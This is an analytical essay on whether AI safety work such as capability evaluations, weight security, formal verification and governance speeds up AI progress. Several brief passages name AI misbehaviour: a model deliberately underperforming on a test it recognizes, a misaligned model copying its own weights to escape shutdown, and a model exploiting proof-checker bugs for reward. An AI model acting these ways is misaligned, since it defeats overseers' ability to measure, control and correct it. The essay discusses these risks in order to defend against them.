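Christiano guessed that c was about 0.5 for investment in agents and that k was about 2, so the gain and loss would cancel. His plausible range for c ran from 0 to 0.9, which puts the net result anywhere from −1 to +0.8. He expected c to be lower in areas that already receive a lot of investment, as agents now do. Some of the valuable later days he wanted to save have probably arrived, too. Both changes make the argument weaker than it was in 2023.

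Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from accelerating AI development. One of his reasons was that such information is most useful to people outside the field, because AI researchers already have a good sense of what models can do. This is a good argument for informing lawmakers, but the same information also reaches investors, who may respond by funding faster development.

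### Precautions

The simplest precaution is to keep the test private. METR runs its private tasks only where the model's provider will not retain the data, and Epoch AI has published just 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. Privacy also makes the results more trustworthy. METR founder Beth Barnes said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a model might recognize a test it had read about online and deliberately do badly.

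Another precaution is to measure a proxy for the dangerous capability. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that is related to weapons or needed before someone could make them. Its developers removed the most sensitive material so that they could publish the rest. This reduces the risk of helping an attacker, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

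Evaluators can also withhold details. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or the design of its agents. Christiano thought METR should eventually share much more.

Developers and evaluators can restrict access to the models and the testing systems. Developers sometimes give trusted evaluators access to models with the safeguards turned off, and it would be dangerous to offer the public the same access. These tests need tight security, and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that it had changed its own security measures.

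Keeping evaluation tasks secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. Epoch AI's June 2026 update corrected errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems, and outsiders might have caught some of these errors sooner if they could have seen the problems. Secrecy also doesn't stop a published score from attracting investment. An evaluator worried about this could give the detailed results to governments and developers first, or report only whether a model passed a risk threshold, but the public would then know less about the danger.

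### The benefit for risk decisions

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

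The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level and strengthened the model's safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

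OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating when it launched the model in November, before AISI's report. The report gave outsiders independent evidence about a rating in which the company had a commercial interest. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also told organizations to reassess their defenses now.

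The report could have its own externality if it leads companies to compete for better results on the range. It is good publicity for OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later. But those companies already know that customers will pay for models that can find security flaws, so the report probably gives them little extra reason to build such models.

The benefit and the acceleration can therefore have different lead times. The earlier formula, L(s − x·g), assumed that they were the same. If L₁ is the lead time for the safety benefit and L₂ is the lead time for the acceleration, then

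net benefit = s·L₁ − x·g·L₂

In the earlier example, a six-month lead gave a benefit of 6 and a harm of 0.9. If developers would have found the useful parts within one month, the harm falls to 0.15 and the benefit stays at 6. Independent tests of specific dangers plausibly fit this pattern, because a company can build its own training tasks but cannot provide an outside check on itself.

Evaluation can also speed up a release if it shows that a model doesn't need stronger safeguards. This is mostly harmless when the test is accurate, but a weak test could let a company release a dangerous model sooner. Barnes would put more emphasis on testing a company's most capable existing models before it trains the next one. Once a dangerous model exists, someone can steal it, and staff will want to use it. A test that persuaded a company to postpone a training run would slow capabilities, making the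 acceleration A negative.

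## Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can run it without the developer's filters or monitors. With some further training, the thief can usually remove its refusals as well. Weight security, the work of preventing such theft, includes ordinary computer security, guards at data centers, background checks on staff, and hardware that keeps the weights encrypted.

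The size of a large model gives defenders an advantage. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second could send all of it out of a data center in 27 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The developer could still send about 400 answers of 3 kilobytes each per second. Stealing a copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take less than five days, so the limit works only alongside good monitoring.

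### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attack that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
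| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

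A developer can reach the lower levels mostly with good industry practice. SL3 requires the developer to keep the weights on fewer machines, give fewer people access to them, and watch for disloyal staff. The highest levels require isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, and special hardware that processes requests without exposing the weights. Some of this technology did not exist in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

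The staff and budgets in the table may already be out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI models can now break into a hardened simulated company network unaided, so one person with a strong model might be able to carry out an attack that used to take a team. Controls that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore no longer meet it.

No leading developer appears to have announced that it has reached SL4 or SL5. Anthropic's stricter standard of May 2025 combined more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and two-person approval for access to the weights. It mainly targeted sophisticated attackers outside governments, which makes it roughly comparable to SL3, but it didn't cover some insiders whom SL3 covers. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale directly and recommends up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

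Nobody could yet certify a developer at SL5 with much confidence, because the detailed requirements are still being developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from 2026, describes the level as one that could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. Even assessment against a good standard mostly shows whether the controls are in place, and a determined break-in attempt by outside experts would be better evidence that they work.

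### Why the area usually ranks low

Access controls do not make a model more intelligent or cheaper to train, so their direct capability externality is about zero. Neither Critch nor Hendrycks and Woodside scored weight security. The closest entry in the 2022 ranking, AI for cyberdefense, received a favorable assessment for the same reason.

Controls can also slow research down. A researcher may have to wait for a colleague's approval, work on an isolated network, or do without a convenient tool. If this takes up 2 percent of capability researchers' time for a year, and progress slows in proportion, AI arrives about a week later, so the acceleration A is negative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its capability gains compared with competitors and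 affect its revenue.

Security controls also slow down safety researchers, especially those who need access to a model's weights to study its internals. The SL5 standard therefore calls for security that interferes as little as possible with productive work. Research into less disruptive controls helps safety teams, but it also saves capability teams some time.

Finally, security makes it harder for thieves to acquire capabilities, but rivals can copy an AI company's work in other ways. A rival can distill a model by sending it many questions through its ordinary paid service and training another model on the answers. A rival can also learn the developer's training methods, which may help with every later model, while stolen weights provide only one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, and notes that some of it can be conveyed in a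 brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Isolating the weights does little to keep this knowledge from leaking.

### Protecting the return on training

Security could still bring AI sooner by making training more profitable. A company has less reason to spend billions of dollars on a model if a competitor can take it. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic described its weights as high-value targets for state espionage in the prospectus for its stock-market debut, and warned investors that competitors could launch similar products at lower cost by copying its models through distillation or other means.

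The size of the effect depends on how likely theft is and how much it would cost the company. If q is the probability that someone steals a model while it is still selling well, and f is the share of its revenue that the company would then lose, the expected loss is

q × f

With q at 10 percent and f at 20 percent, perfect security would save 2 percent of revenue. If investment and the pace of progress both rose by 2 percent for a year, AI would arrive about a week sooner. This estimate is probably too high, because extra investment has diminishing returns and no company can prevent every theft.

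The share f may also be small. A spy agency can't openly sell a stolen American model to American banks, and a newer model usually replaces the stolen one within months. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, Meta kept training models and published the next version's weights itself that July. NVIDIA and DeepSeek also give away the weights of strong models and keep training new ones, although NVIDIA can make its money back by selling chips.

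Investors don't seem to require protection against theft before they fund training. Anthropic's record share sale succeeded despite the warnings, and EconoTimes reports that the shares opened 34 percent above the offering price. The company might have raised even more with better security, but it evidently wasn't short of investment.

### Government and corporate customers

Another possible externality is that security lets developers sell to more customers. Large companies and government agencies often refuse to buy software from a supplier that can't pass a security review. In the United States, a cloud service normally needs authorization under a program called FedRAMP before federal agencies can use it.

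Customers' security reviews mostly concern their own data, not the supplier's model weights. Protecting that data also helps protect the weights at the lower RAND security levels, since a system that keeps criminals away from customers' files will also keep some of them away from the weights. A developer must protect customer data to sell its products, so it would do this work without encouragement from safety researchers. A bank has much less reason to ask whether a foreign intelligence agency could steal the model it rents.

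Hardware that protects weights while a model runs is an exception. Many customers would like to run a model in their own data center, and some governments want the model to stay within their borders. A developer may refuse because it can't guard the weights there. With such hardware, the developer could accept more of these customers and use more data centers. Of all the work on weight security, this probably has the clearest commercial externality, although SL5 also requires it.

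Governments can also stop a company from selling its models. Zhou reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the department lifted the restrictions. Better weight security might not have prevented this, because a government may object to who is using a model as well as to who might steal it. But a company that officials trust to keep its models from foreign states is more likely to be allowed to sell them.

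### Security as a condition of training

The strongest argument for an externality comes from companies' safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied in 2024 included a commitment to protect weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves as models became more dangerous. A company that keeps such a commitment can't go ahead with a stronger model until its security is good enough, so a researcher who improves security lets the company go ahead sooner.

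Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' capabilities to work such as alignment.

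The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. EconoTimes reports that the prospectus gave protection against weight theft as the reason, without mentioning alignment. This was probably the same delay, and the stated reason suggests that security mattered at least as much as alignment.

Two kinds of security work have opposite effects here. Persuading a company to adopt a higher standard delays training, while making that standard easier to meet shortens the delay. When a company also has an alignment standard, the run can start only at

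start date = the later of (security ready, alignment ready)

Security research has a capability externality only while security is the last requirement a developer must meet before proceeding. If security is ready on January 10 and alignment on January 20, finishing the security work a week earlier doesn't let the developer proceed any sooner.

A company can also drop the requirement. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how Anthropic revised its framework and dropped several commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that following that rule while competitors did not would fail to make the world safer. The delay in November was therefore a choice Anthropic could have reversed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay might be part of a normal cycle, in which the company had just finished pretraining some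 models and would use its computers for the next stages of training anyway. If so, better security would not have brought the next run forward. The argument would apply more widely if governments adopted Amodei's proposal to block training that lacks matching improvements in safety and security.

#### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

Even if security caused the whole delay, the effect on the pace of AI was probably small. The median estimate of two to three days that Lifland reported on December 1 comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own model of AI progress. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Its staff can still improve training methods, with help from existing models. The run planned for January can use what they learn in the meantime, so the resulting model may be better than the one they would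 have started in November.

Gould and Bostock similarly explain that waiting periods have modest effects because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, but Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because losing six weeks can erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor without greatly changing when anyone first builds a dangerous system.

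The estimate also gives a rough upper limit on how much security research could speed up dangerous capabilities by shortening such a delay. If the effect is proportional, a security team that finished a week early would bring them forward by a third to half of a day.

### The leading developer and everyone else

Most estimates of A concern when the first developer reaches a given level of capability. For weight security, the date when others reach it matters at least as much, and the two dates can move in opposite directions. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Better security could raise investment enough to speed the leader up by a week, while preventing a rival nine months behind from catching up by stealing the weights.

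| Situation | Leader reaches a dangerous level | Rival reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security, and the rival steals the model | Month 24 | Month 25 |
| Strong security | Month 23.75 | Month 33 |

Suppose security research lets the leader reach a given capability level a quarter of a month sooner and makes the rival reach it eight months later. Security would then increase risk only if a month of acceleration at the leader were more than 32 times as dangerous as a month at the rival (8 ÷ 0.25). But the rival might never have stolen the weights. If the chance of theft was one in ten, the rival's expected delay is 0.8 months and the threshold falls to 3.2. Someone who fears the first very capable system above all, and doubts that anyone would steal it, could reasonably conclude that security research does slight harm, but anyone worried about terrorists, careless rivals or hostile states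 would need extreme assumptions to agree.

Distillation and leaked training methods would reduce the benefit, because the rival would reach the dangerous level before month 33 without stealing any weights.

Security may also change how fast the leader wants to go. A company that expects a rival to steal its next model gains little from pausing, since the rival may not pause. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that American companies had become more willing to slow down partly because they had made distillation harder and Chinese developers were falling behind. If that is right, good security can preserve a lead of some months, though the leader still has to choose to spend that time on safety. Lifland doubts that this is enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement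 with China.

### What companies would pay for unprompted

Companies wanted to protect their weights well before frameworks required it. According to an explanation quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI offers outsiders its most capable models through an online service so that it keeps control of the weights. Companies probably have enough commercial reason to fund most defenses against criminals, competitors and employees who might sell a copy, roughly SL2 and much of SL3. A safety researcher who works on these defenses therefore has little counterfactual impact.

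Demand is weaker for defenses against states, because most of the harm from a state stealing a model would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a company's best model, and the theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion. A company that considers only its own losses would pay up to $100 million a year to prevent the theft, but preventing it is worth $2.6 billion a year to society. If SL5 costs $500 million a year, the company won't buy it, even though it is worth about five times that much to society.

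Anthropic's delay suggests that some companies will do more than this calculation predicts. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' interests. Less cautious developers may provide only as much security as their customers demand.

The model itself could also be an attacker, one that RAND's scale of human groups fits poorly. A misaligned model might try to copy its own weights to an outside computer, where its developer could no longer shut it down. Limits on outgoing traffic and strict access rules also help against this, but few customers ask for protection against it.

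Outside funders can therefore do the most good with work on SL4 and SL5, such as secure hardware, isolated networks that researchers can still use comfortably, and tests of whether the defenses hold. Companies have limited reason to pay for this work themselves, so outside funding would probably bring the safety benefit much sooner. Hardware that also opens new markets deserves more scrutiny, but companies will want it for that purpose anyway, so an outside project would probably speed up the protection more than the sales.

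## Formal verification

Formal verification can mean proving that software does what its designers specified, which could be done for some of the software that guards a model's weights. The term also covers proofs about neural networks and the checking of mathematical theorems by computer. These three activities share tools, but their capability externalities differ too much for a single rank.

### Proofs about neural networks

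Testing a network shows how it behaves on the inputs someone tried, while verification covers a whole set of inputs. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the verifier has to prove that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that differs only slightly from a particular photograph of a cat, and Y every output that ranks "cat" first. A proof that every input in X produces an output in Y would rule out attacks that adversarial training only makes harder to find.

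Such proofs scale poorly because most networks are built from units that switch between two modes. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs a + b. The output never exceeds 1. A quick method that bounds each unit separately gives an upper bound of 1 for both a and b, and therefore 2 for the output. An exact method gives the correct bound by handling positive and negative x separately. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 10⁹⁰, and language models have millions of units. Good verifiers skip most of the cases, but no known exact method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

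Language models also lack a usable Y, the set of allowed outputs. For example, nobody can write a formula that defines which answers would not help someone make a weapon.

The problem is easier for a network that controls a machine. Nora Ammann, in the program thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), concedes that a direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and suggests looking for a certificate instead. A classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

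V(next state) < V(current state)

If this inequality holds at every state except the desired one, then under mild conditions the system settles toward that state. A second network can learn V. The verifier then only has to confirm the inequality, which takes far less work than finding V.

### Proofs about software

Ordinary programs follow explicit rules, so they are easier to reason about than neural networks. A typical specification requires that, for every input with property P, the output has property Q. The website of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, gives the example of searching a sorted list for a number. The proof shows that if the search finds nothing, the number isn't in the part of the list it searched. A tester could miss an error that occurs only with lists of one length, but the proof covers every length.

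The best-known practical success came from HACMS, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers when run on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But verifying seL4 took roughly 20 person-years for only about 8,700 lines of code. AI could greatly reduce the labor such proofs require.

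A proof covers only the properties in the specification. If nobody specified how long a program may take, an attacker might still learn a secret by timing it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed extending such guarantees to advanced AI. They argued that once a system passes a certain threshold of risk or capability, its developer should have to demonstrate that it is safe, as the builders of critical infrastructure already must. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. Ammann's example of a specification limits the added probability of harm. With M as the world model, it amounts to

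P_M(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P_M(harm if nobody acts) + ε

A proof is only as reliable as the model of the environment it assumes. A model of a power grid can be quite accurate, but a model of how people respond to an AI's advice would be much less reliable.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work toward this goal since mid-2024, with David Dalrymple as the first director of its program. The original plan was to show that AI could be valuable under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

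ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had canceled funding for a team to develop specialized AI because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive by default. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modeling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

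The program has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million is going to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents the work as a defense against AI-enabled attacks and says the projects will run in eight-week sprints. The safety benefit is now easier to achieve than the one proposed in 2024, but it is smaller because a verified firewall doesn't make the AI on either side of it safer.

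ARIA is open about the tools' capability externality. Dalrymple said that AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train models on, and that ARIA would release its toolkit so they could use it to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". He called this a win-win, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable.

### Why a proof checker is useful for training

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof, can serve directly as a reward for reinforcement learning:

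R = 1 if the kernel accepts the proof, and 0 if it doesn't

A model's average reward is then exactly its rate of success.

A proof checker's exactness matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a theorem and one is valid. An AI judge that approves the valid proof and 1 percent of the others will approve about ten invalid proofs, so about 91 percent of the rewards will go to mistakes. A sound proof checker would approve none of the invalid proofs. Lean also checks each step without the human labels that process supervision needed, although a valid step may not help complete the proof.

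The main weakness of this reward is that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Google DeepMind addressed this by training AlphaProof on a huge number of problems of varying difficulty, as it described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

1. A Gemini model translated about a million ordinary math problems into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the number of resulting formal statements at 80 million.
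2. A second model searched for a proof or disproof of each. Mistranslations did little harm because, as Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* explains, the team just needed many problems stated in Lean.
3. Each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the model, which could then solve harder problems.
4. During the competition, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

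AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

Google DeepMind also tested a system that reasoned in ordinary language, with promising results. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard that way, without Lean. Proof checkers were therefore only one route to strong mathematical reasoning, which lowers any estimate of how much they sped up AI. It's also uncertain how much skill at Lean helps with tasks that have no exact check, such as planning a business or choosing a research question.

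The reward is exact only if the checker and the problem statement are correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, notes that Lean has had the kind of bug that could let it accept a false proof. A model under strong training pressure might find another. The post therefore recommends extra tests when AI wrote the code, including a check that the code proves the theorem its author describes.

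### The mathematics of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the solution was fully written in Lean. That month, Anthropic released a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to produce it.

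The startup Axiom Math then formalized a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

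The Fermat and classification projects translated existing proofs, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was new. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. There was no ordinary paper in English (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

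Mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the proof. They worked from an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

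People could trust the proof before they understood it. A day later, Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still relied on thirteen unproved assumptions about the argument. Being able to trust the proof anyway is a striking success for the central idea of Guaranteed Safe AI, that people can rely on an untrusted system's work if a small trusted program checks it. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because experts had already agreed on a short, precise statement of the hypothesis, and no such definition of "safe" exists.

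These achievements don't show how much the models learned from proof-checker rewards rather than from other training. Lean may have helped the agents at least as much while they worked as it did in training. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love how it lets them work with people they have never met. Lean's kernel catches invalid steps no matter who wrote them, so dozens of AI agents can combine their work too.

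### How much of this came from safety research?

De Moura created the Lean language in 2013, and it later attracted mathematicians and programmers, according to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that now develops it. De Moura (2025) recounts an early success among mathematicians. In November 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem because he still had "some small lingering doubts" about his own proof. By May 2021, a team led by Johan Commelin had verified the step that worried him most.

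AI companies also had their own reasons to use Lean. OpenAI was training a language model on its own successful Lean proofs by early 2022. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, the method that had mastered chess and Go. Google DeepMind says the system would have been impossible without the people who built Lean and its mathematical library. Safety research can have played almost no role in this work, since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared only two months before AlphaProof's results, and ARIA's program was just starting.

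The influence may even have run mostly the other way. Christian Szegedy, who coauthored the 2024 proposal with Dalrymple, had argued in 2020 that automatically translating mathematics into formal language was a promising path to general AI.

Safety funding could contribute more to AI capabilities from now on, because ARIA is building tools for fleets of agents and giving them away. If the toolkit sped up AI progress by 1 percent and companies would otherwise have needed three months to build something as good, it would bring AI forward by about a day. Dalrymple's reason for canceling the machine-learning work suggests that this lead time is short.

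### Which activities deserve a low-externality label?

Network verification has low capability externalities. The verifier leaves the network unchanged, and developers who train a network to be easy to verify usually lose some accuracy. Success could help sell neural controllers for aircraft or power grids, but those are specific applications. Delaney and colleagues also found that AI companies neglect this work. The main doubt is how much it benefits safety, since the methods don't yet work on the models that cause the most concern.

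Software verification deserves a low-externality ranking when its output is a particular verified program, such as a firewall or an operating-system kernel. General tools that help AI write proofs do not, because companies can train models on them. ARIA hopes its tools will let AI work in areas where people now have to supervise every step. If AI research were one of those areas, the indirect externality could be large. Within such a program, helping people write and audit specifications looks safer than automating the search for proofs. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications as proofs become easier to produce, and a proof-checking kernel cannot verify that a specification captures what people want.

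Automated theorem proving in mathematics should not count as safety research, even when a safety organization pays for it. A better prover is a more capable reasoner, and every problem stated in Lean is a potential training task. One more safety researcher would probably change little, because companies already do this work. Testing proof checkers is a better use of safety funding, since a flaw in a checker's kernel could reward a model for cheating and undermine the guarantees people hope to get from formal verification.

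## Governance and public advocacy

Laws, standards, treaties and campaigns contain no method for training a model, so their direct capability externality is zero. Governance is also the only one of the eight areas that can deliberately slow the whole industry. These two facts make it the strongest candidate for the lowest rank, although neither of the earlier rankings scored it. Its indirect externalities are harder to dismiss, because public warnings about powerful AI helped prompt the founding of some of the companies that now lead the field.

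### A legal limit on capability growth

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government limit capability growth directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text for discussion on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

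Under one bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval only before a company releases an advanced model, so a company waiting for approval might still use the model to build the next one. A third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

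The SAFE AI Act might never slow AI development. It has one Republican sponsor, and CAISI would not have to use its power to set limits. Once the bill became law, the commerce secretary could almost immediately start issuing emergency orders to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028.

The wait for a limit could even cause some acceleration, because a company that expects one has a reason to finish its largest training runs first. Economists describe a similar effect in fuel markets, called the green paradox, in which owners of oil may pump it faster if they expect a carbon tax.

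### How much a limit could slow AI

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that companies then shift computing power away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on this research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress in which AI improves AI) by a year.

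This is far more than the two or three days Lifland reported for Anthropic's pretraining delay. Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Gould and Bostock estimate the effect of a 60-day wait at 126 days. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they could share the same errors.

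A one-year delay is large enough that even a small change in its likelihood matters. If a campaign raised the chance of such a cap from 10 to 11 percent, the expected delay would be

0.01 × 365 ≈ 3.7 days

That would roughly cancel the few days by which Christiano thought his early work on RLHF and language models had brought powerful AI closer.

The cap also has an indirect externality. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Serving more customers brings in more revenue, which can pay for more chips. If the cap ended, the company could move all of that computing power back to capabilities research, and progress might be unusually fast. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that time to set up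 a more lasting system.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that society should work hard to build the ability to restrain AI, and that even temporary success could help significantly. But it also warns that the trade-offs could count against the particular restraints available to governments. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to stop AI and then resume in a worse position, and considers it more promising to adjust the speed as conditions change.

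### Warnings and the founding of AI companies

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yudkowsky had spent about two decades warning that AGI could destroy humanity. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI and helping DeepMind get funding when few others took the subject seriously. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Altman also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

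Altman may have been teasing one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, but the history supports part of the claim. In 2006, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg was already worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Alton credits Yudkowsky with helping introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their first funder.

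Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave others a new reason to worry. In a 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December, promising to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, again with safety as a main purpose. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. The founders wanted to show that a careful company could also succeed commercially. Anthropic's success has also given OpenAI and Google a strong competitor.

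It is far harder to say how much these companies changed the arrival date of advanced AI. Google already had a large AI team when it bought DeepMind, and its researchers later invented the Transformer. Hopes for AI were also enough to draw people into the field without warnings about risk. Amodei, for example, entered in 2014 to speed up medical research and came to appreciate the dangers afterward.

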